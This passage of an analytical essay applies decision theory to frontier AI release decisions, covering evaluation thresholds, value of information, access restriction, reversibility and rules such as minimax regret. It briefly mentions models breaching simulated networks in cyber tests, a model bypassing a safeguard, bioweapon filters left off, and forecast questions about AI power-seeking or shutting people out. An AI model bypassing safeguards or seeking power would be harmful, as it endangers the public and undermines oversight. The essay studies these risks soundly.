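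OpenAI eventually released Astra. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that its tests supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both versions. With safeguards off, both broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, but no defenders were active and a setup error gave the models extra access. The August warning therefore looks justified, although later training may have made the released model more capable than the one OpenAI had tested.

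The release also changes what the rating means in practice. In 2025 Axios described Critical as the level at which a model is unsafe to release publicly. If OpenAI rates a public model Critical, it must be relying on safeguards to make the remaining risk acceptable. The uncertainty then shifts from what Astra can do to how much misuse its safeguards prevent, which tests with the safeguards off can't measure.

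### What outsiders need to judge a decision

To judge whether an error would change a decision, an outsider needs to know how far the estimate is from the limit and how wrong it could be. OpenAI's August statement about Astra gave a verdict and a definition, but not this information. A reader couldn't tell whether Astra had nearly met the definition or the tests were too weak to show that it fell short. The first case would call for better safeguards, while more testing would probably settle the second.

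Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusual because it includes a number. The threshold is crossed if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. The doubling applies to progress per year, not to researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better algorithms together produce a ninefold gain in a baseline year. Doubling that rate would mean two such years of progress in one, or an 81-fold gain.

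The August Risk Report put the speed-up below that threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the report with a private one that Anthropic gave to the evaluator METR. In the public version, AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

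"Not yet by a factor of 2" would be true of both 1.1 and 1.97, but a much smaller error in the estimate could make it false at 1.97. METR's later estimate illustrates how uncertain such figures can be. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports it as a speed-up of about 2, with an interval from 1.3 to 3. If that is a 90% interval and the errors are lognormal, the error factor is about 1.5.

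| Central estimate of the speed-up | Break-even factor | Chance that the true figure is above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.82 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 13% |
| 1.97 | 1.02 | 48% |

The last figure would be somewhat lower if Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high. Even so, readers of the public version could not have known that the conclusion was about as likely to be wrong as right.

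METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. Both can be true because Anthropic had set the threshold as an early warning, so a small error could change whether the models had crossed it without changing whether they were dangerous. On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed from current models.

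Crossing the threshold still matters because, under Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report that covers models above it must go to an outside reviewer if important parts are redacted. The difference between 1.97 and 2.03 could therefore determine whether anyone outside the company has to see the evidence. METR reviewed the August report anyway, as it had the same section of the February report (METR, 2026). But a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a reason to prefer the lower number.

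Outsiders also need to know whether safeguards operate as described. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that filters against biological misuse had been off for eleven months of exchanges with contractors. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, but an estimate that assumed the filters covered all traffic would have been wrong for those eleven months. Outsiders had little chance of finding the error. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing information that it didn't have to.

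### The case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to concentrate on auditing companies' safety claims, at least about loss of control. Cotra's reasons are that the claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might undermine human control. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists by forming hypotheses about risk, looking for ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as they can.

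Cotra expects that companies would learn how their competitors handle practical problems such as monitoring, in enough detail to copy what works. Private sharing between competitors is socially and legally difficult, so they learn mainly from each other's publications. Cotra also thinks scientists outside the companies could help set standards. These scientists would share the harm from a catastrophe but would gain much less than company employees from moving fast, so they might balance safety and speed differently.

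The third benefit is that outsiders could check evaluators' work. If an investigator publishes only a conclusion, readers can't tell whether the investigation was careful or just friendly. With more transparency, they would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but not that it had made every difficult judgement correctly. Transparency also matters for stability calculations, since two competent analysts can derive different error factors from the same tests. Cotra accepts that transparency can't be complete. In its own investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI's models and the company Hugging Face, METR described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

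Companies have reasons to withhold some of this information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training, and some could help malicious actors. A detailed account of how a model bypassed a safeguard, for example, could teach criminals to do the same. The company's policy also allows redactions to comply with the law or protect people's privacy.

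In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". There is a real safety argument for this, because if the danger is that AI is improving too fast, publishing what makes it improve could increase the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

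Anthropic's alternative is to show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions. By October it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and it was working with SecureBio and Accenture. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers at least knew that important evidence was missing. This is much better than relying on the company's word, and it may be the best option available for details that would help an attacker.

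This substitute is weaker when the evidence is ambiguous. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion. If only one organisation sees the evidence, the public gets one interpretation and can't tell how much others would disagree.

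Much of the information a stability check requires is less sensitive than the evidence behind it. A central estimate, a range and a threshold reveal little about how to train a model or attack a computer network. OpenAI's framework already requires the company to document the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold, which is close to a break-even analysis written in words. If OpenAI published those conditions with each release, outsiders would know which new evidence should change the decision. The figure of 1.97 became public in November, so Anthropic could probably have published a similar estimate in August without revealing how it trains its models.

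## What to do when the decision is fragile

When a plausible error would reverse a release decision, the developer can try to get a better estimate. A better estimate can be worth billions of dollars or nothing, and the developer can work out roughly how much before paying for a study. If better information would come too late or cost too much, the developer can look for an option that is acceptable whichever estimate is right.

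### What better information is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding instead of after. Analysts have measured it as an expected sum of money since at least 1959, according to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*. Its upper limit is the value of perfect information:

value of perfect information = expected result if the developer learns the truth before choosing − expected result of the best choice now

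If a release has a benefit of $5 billion a year and a median expected harm of $1 billion a year, with a 90% error factor of 10, the mean harm is $2.7 billion a year. The expected net gain is $2.3 billion a year, so the developer should release. If it could learn the true harm first, it would withhold the model in the 12.5% of cases where release does more harm than good. Withholding would save nearly $8 billion a year on average in those cases, so perfect information is worth about $1 billion a year.

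If the probability and the size of the harm are each uncertain by a factor of 10, the mean harm is $7.1 billion and the developer should withhold release. With perfect information, the developer would find release worthwhile 79% of the time and gain an average of $3.9 billion a year in those cases, so the information is worth about $3.1 billion a year.

A study that reduces uncertainty has value for the decision only if some possible result would lead the developer to choose differently. With a benefit of $100 billion and a single error factor of 10, the experts are just as uncertain about the harm, but perfect information is worth only about $28 million a year.

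No real study gives perfect information. The table shows what a study would be worth in the $5 billion case with a single error factor of 10, depending on how much uncertainty it leaves.

| Error factor after the study | Value of the study per year |
|---|---|
| 8 | $0.16 billion |
| 5 | $0.55 billion |
| 3 | $0.79 billion |
| 1 (perfect information) | $0.97 billion |

A precise study of the wrong quantity can also be worthless. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a paper on companies adopting AI, describes a "shadow run", a trial that records an AI system's errors but not the value of its work. Such a trial is worth nothing to a company that is unsure about the value, though the company might still run it to learn about the risk. Similarly, if a release decision depends on how many criminals would use the model, another test of the model's hacking ability won't help.

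Waiting for results also reduces a test's value. In *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) compared two tests of a hypothetical chemical whose toxicity was uncertain by seven orders of magnitude. One test took a year and narrowed the range to four orders of magnitude, while the other took five years and narrowed it to two. If both gave results immediately, the slower test would be worth $36.7 billion and the faster one $31.4 billion. Accounting for people's exposure to the chemical during the wait lowered these values to $23.1 billion and $28.9 billion, making the faster test more valuable. The slower test did better when the initial uncertainty was only five orders of magnitude.

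Delaying a model's release means losing the benefit it would have provided in the meantime. If a newer model will replace it in a year and a study would reduce the error factor from 10 to 5, the developer should wait for the study only if it takes less than about ten weeks. If the model will stay useful for three years, the limit is about seven months. A developer that would otherwise withhold the model loses nothing by waiting, so it can wait for a much slower study.

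### Questions that would change people's minds

Forecasters can't learn in time whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, but they may learn something that helps them estimate the risk. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for questions whose answers would change people's forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would substantially change their estimates, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the extinction risk if it happened. They gave quick forecasts on all 75 questions and more careful ones on a shortlist.

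A question scores well if the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot. A score of 100% would mean the answer settled whether extinction will happen. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3%. The second-best, about whether AI systems would shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or the internet by 2030, scored 3.6%. The best of ten popular questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold scored 0.3%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

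Eight people is a very small sample, and the 2030 question about people being shut out got its score partly because one person would react strongly to it. Each question also had at least one respondent who would learn little or nothing from the answer. The scores depend on people's predictions of how they would change their own minds, which nobody can check until the questions resolve.

The score that McCaslin and colleagues call "value of information" measures a change in belief but doesn't account for what anyone could do about it. If AI systems started shutting people out, the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.25% to about 3.4%, and the experts' from 17% to about 32%. For a policy that is worthwhile above a 1% risk, this would change the superforecasters' decision but not the experts', who would already favour the policy. For a policy that is worthwhile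 above 20%, it would change only the experts' decision.

The two camps also want different evidence. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the people most worried about AI expected to learn most from questions about alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. Before paying for a study, a developer with divided advisers should therefore ask each of them which result would change their recommendation. If no result would, the money is better spent on safeguards.

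### Restricting access

A developer that can't reduce its uncertainty can sometimes make the uncertainty matter less. Access for selected users reduces both the benefit and the harm, and the break-even factor changes accordingly:

new break-even factor = old break-even factor × share of benefit kept / share of harm kept

Restricting a public service to selected users who account for 60% of its benefit and 10% of its harm raises the break-even factor from 5 to 30. With an error factor of 10, the chance that the release does more harm than good falls from 12.5% to less than 1%.

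Restricting access makes the decision more fragile if it removes a larger share of the benefit than of the harm. Suppose the identity checks deter most ordinary customers but not determined attackers, leaving 20% of the benefit and 40% of the harm. The factor then falls from 5 to 2.5. These shares are also estimates, and often poor ones, like the multipliers in the cyber calculation. If selected users cause 30% of the harm instead of 10%, the factor is 10 rather than 30.

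The factor of 30 applies only to the choice between selected access and withholding. Selected access provides $2 billion a year less benefit than a public service but avoids 90% of the harm. It is the better choice if the public service would cause more than $2.2 billion of harm a year. The median estimate of that harm is $1 billion, which favours the public service, but the mean is $2.7 billion, which favours selected access.

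### Keeping the ability to retreat

Ziosi and colleagues list halting deployment and recalling a model among the possible responses when its risk remains unacceptable. Being able to do this can be worth more than any study. Suppose the model will be useful for three years, and monitoring it for six months would reveal its true yearly harm. A developer that hosts the model can then shut it down if the harm exceeds the benefit. The table gives the expected net gain over the three years, assuming both kinds of release have the same yearly benefit and harm.

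| 90% error factor | Release that can't be reversed | Release that can end after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on expected harm as a whole | $7.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| 10 on p and 10 on H, independently | −$6.3 billion | $6.7 billion |

In the lower row, the developer should reject an irreversible release but go ahead with a reversible one, even though the estimated benefit and harm are the same for both.

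Those figures overstate the value of monitoring. In this case the harm is a catastrophe with a yearly probability of about 1 in 1,000, so the developer would learn almost nothing from six months without one. It has to look for earlier signs, such as attempted misuse, stolen accounts and safeguards that failed without causing damage. It also has to be willing to end or restrict the service if those signs appear. By then it will have customers who depend on the model and revenue to lose, so it should decide before the release which signs would lead to either step.

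A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. In the $5 billion case, moving from a public service to open weights appeared to gain $100 million a year on the median estimate, but it loses about $570 million a year on the mean. If the developer instead ran the service first and learned the true harm, it would publish the weights in 56% of cases, and the choice would be worth an average of $170 million a year from then on.

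A staged release lets developers learn while the possible harm is still small. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, finds that a pilot is better than either immediate deployment or passive waiting if the company learns enough from it at a limited cost. But the pilot has to be large enough to reveal the problem. A trial with 1,000 vetted users will probably miss a kind of misuse that one member of the public in 100,000 would attempt.

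*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models how a regulator should control the pace at which a technology expands. In the model, people learn about the technology both by using it more widely, which risks spreading something dangerous, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. Expansion can't be reversed. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society does from success or suffer less from harm. The paper proves that the best worst-case guarantee comes from limiting how far the firm can expand in each period and revising that limit as evidence arrives. If the firm expands more slowly than the limit allows, it does so because it may learn something that makes waiting worthwhile, and society does at least as well as the regulator planned.

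The proof supports a limit on the pace of expansion but doesn't establish how high the limit should be. The regulator still has to estimate the chance that the technology is dangerous, and an error in that estimate makes the limit too high or too low. The assumption of irreversibility fits published weights better than a hosted service, but published weights are also the hardest to release in stages, because anyone who gets an early copy can pass it on.

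### Rules that choose differently from the same numbers

Sometimes the developer has to choose with the evidence and options it has. The table shows the yearly net gain, in billions of dollars, from four options at four possible levels of harm. Each level is the harm that a public service would cause. Releasing open weights brings $5.5 billion of benefit and 1.4 times that harm, while limiting access to selected users brings $3 billion of benefit and a tenth of that harm.

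| Option | Harm of $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 5.4 | 4.1 | −8.5 | −64.5 |
| Public service | 4.9 | 4.0 | −5.0 | −45.0 |
| Selected users | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assumed probability | 40% | 50% | 9% | 1% |

Decision theorists agree that a developer should discard any option that another option matches or beats at every level, but this rules out none of the four options here. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that there is no single best way to choose among the remaining options. Several reasonable rules give different answers in this case.

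| Rule | How it chooses | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | Highest gain at the most likely level of harm | Open weights |
| Expected value | Highest average gain | Public service |
| Tenfold safety margin | Most beneficial option whose benefit is at least ten times its most likely harm | Selected users |
| Minimax regret | Smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an option and the best one at that level | Selected users |
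| Robust decision-making | Gain of at least $1 billion at as many levels as possible | Selected users |
| Worst case | Best result at the worst level | Withhold |

The public service has the highest average, $3.1 billion against $2.8 billion for selected users, although it isn't the best option at any of the four levels. This result is fragile because selected users would have the higher average if the probability of the worst level were 2% instead of 1%, and that of the lowest level were 39%.

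The worst-case rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, does not use those probabilities. Leonard Savage criticised it in 1951 as too pessimistic and suggested minimax regret instead. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they agree only in special cases. Here the worst-case rule avoids a possible loss of $2 billion by giving up a gain of about $3 billion at the two most likely levels. Minimax regret counts both the possible loss and the missed gain, and it favours selected access, which is never more than $2.4 billion worse than the best option. Withholding can be $5.4 billion worse, and a public service $45 billion worse.

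Both rules depend heavily on which levels of harm the analyst includes. Removing the $50 billion column changes the worst-case choice from withholding to selected users. The minimax-regret choice changes to withholding if the analyst adds a column for any harm above about $84 billion. Neither rule takes into account how likely each level of harm is, so someone who wants a particular answer can often get it by adding or removing an extreme case. Dominitz and Manski warn against leaving out credible possibilities and against including so many that the evidence no longer matters.

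Climate economists have more experience with these rules. They most often deal with deep uncertainty by changing assumptions to see whether the result holds, according to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), but some use minimax regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied minimax regret across 100 versions of a climate model and found that it favoured faster emissions cuts. In the table above, it favours a compromise. Whether minimax regret favours caution or permissiveness depends on which mistake would be worse.

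Safety margins are simpler to apply, but the choice of margin can decide the result. A threefold margin would allow open weights, but a fourfold or fivefold margin would select the public service. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI companies often include no margin in their thresholds.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a more limited form of worst-case reasoning, in which a regulator's promises must hold for every value it can't rule out. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling of roughly 1% and to delay AI development by no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to cut the danger from the final model 57-fold, which takes at least 17.2 months, and development can last at most 30 months. The regulator can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed (an error factor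 of 1.75), and nobody has measured how productive it is.

A developer that trusts its probabilities should use expected value. If it doesn't trust them, minimax regret is usually more sensible than the worst-case rule, provided someone else can check the list of harm levels. Trying several rules takes little work. In this example, three of the six rules lead to the selected-users option, and changing one probability by only one point would make the expected-value rule lead there too.

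### Why the safest-looking option tends to disappoint

People who choose the option with the lowest estimated risk should expect its risk to be higher than estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that choosing the option with the best estimate leads to this kind of disappointment on average, even when the individual estimates are unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too favourable, so the top option's estimate tends to be too favourable. In the paper's simplest example, quoted on the forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate then averages 0.85. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, and this finding still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures.

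Choosing the option with the lowest estimated risk can greatly understate AI risk because the estimates are so uncertain. Suppose a developer compares five sets of safeguards, each of which would actually leave $1 billion a year of harm. If the estimates have independent error factors of 10, the lowest will typically be about $200 million, a fifth of the true figure. A release that appears to have a break-even factor of 5 may have no margin. The same error occurs if a company gets five estimates of one model's risk and relies on the lowest.

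The curse also pushes choices towards the options that people understand least. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post by titotal, simulated a choice among 30 charity projects. Half the projects had estimates with errors four times as large as the rest, but their true effects were no better on average. Choosing the project with the highest estimate meant choosing one of the more uncertain projects 93% of the time, and this was usually the wrong choice. For the same reason, a new, little-tested safeguard could rank above a well-tested one.

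Smith and Winkler's correction for the curse moves each estimate towards what is typical for such options. Harm estimates are uncertain by multiples, so the correction applies to their logarithms:

corrected estimate = typical harm × (estimate / typical harm)^α

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

Suppose the typical harm is $1 billion, 90% of true values lie within a factor of 3 of it, and the estimates have an error factor of 10. Then α is 0.19, and an estimate of $100 million becomes about $650 million. But to apply the formula, the developer would have to know how much the true values vary, and it sees only estimates. The formula can also overcorrect, because errors shared by all the options, such as a wrong count of attackers, weaken the curse. A more practical remedy is to have different experts re-estimate the chosen option's harm without seeing the first estimate,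 and to use their figure for the decision.

### The cost of too much caution

Withholding a model can also lead to deaths. If the whole $5 billion benefit came from better medicine, withholding the model would lead to about 500 deaths a year, valuing each life at $10 million. Nobody could name those people, so they are easy to leave out of a safety report. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the possible errors on both sides for a proposed treaty to halt frontier AI. Wrongly carrying on could result in human extinction, while countries that wrongly stop lose medical, scientific, economic and military benefits and may fall behind countries that didn't sign.

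Restriction can also weaken defence by keeping a model from defenders. The firms that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed. An estimate of how many attacks a restriction prevents should therefore subtract the attacks that defenders would have stopped with the model.

Gan estimates how much customers lose when AI development is delayed for safety. One policy in the scenario delays development and puts far more computing power into safety research. It leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as the scenario assumes, and didn't have to allow for it being less productive, it could choose a policy with a smaller loss of 4.1%.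 These numbers rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and 75% is a very high estimate. If the true risk at full speed were 1%, customers would lose just as much from the same delay, but it could reduce the risk by at most one percentage point.

The usual argument for waiting is that delayed benefits can still arrive later, while nobody can undo a catastrophe. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model supports this, since restraint now preserves the option to stop if bad news comes. The argument is weaker if nobody will learn anything by waiting, or if a rival will release an equivalent model anyway. It also doesn't hold for people who die before the benefits reach them.

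Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, which is a strong reason not to publish them while the risk estimates are poor. Irreversibility is a much weaker reason to withhold the model from everyone, because a developer can shut down a hosted service. The exception is a harm that could become irreversible within weeks of release, such as an epidemic, because shutting down the service would be too late.

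### Reporting the decision

A developer can make almost any release look sound by choosing the decision rule after seeing the results. *agent-risk* (2026), a framework for assessing changes to AI agents, addresses this by setting the definition of loss and the decision rule before anyone reads the results. It also represents unresolved cases as ranges in the decision, instead of guessing how they would have turned out.

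A report on a release decision can be short. The table shows one for the $5 billion case with an error factor of 10, using harm figures for a public service.

| What to report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options | Withhold, selected users, public service, open weights |
| Rule, fixed in advance | Highest expected value, using mean harm |
| Error factor | 10 on expected harm, giving a median of $1 billion and a mean of $2.7 billion a year |
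| Decision | Selected users, with an expected gain of $2.7 billion a year, against $2.3 billion for a public service |
| Break-even factors | Withholding is better if mean harm is more than 11 times higher; a public service is better if it is more than 17% lower |
| Other inputs that flip it | Error factor below 8; selected users provide less than 52% of the benefit, or cause more than 25% of the harm |
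| Evidence that would reverse it | Towards withholding: a credible way for the model to cause over $30 billion of expected harm a year. Towards a public service: a study showing that far fewer criminals would use it than the experts assumed |

The decision to release the model in some form is robust, but the choice between selected users and a public service is fragile. A reader who thinks the experts' error factor should be 5 can see from the table that they would choose the public service, and that they disagree with the report about how uncertain the experts are. The report should also set a date for reviewing the estimates, which the developer should bring forward if it finds any of the evidence in the last row.
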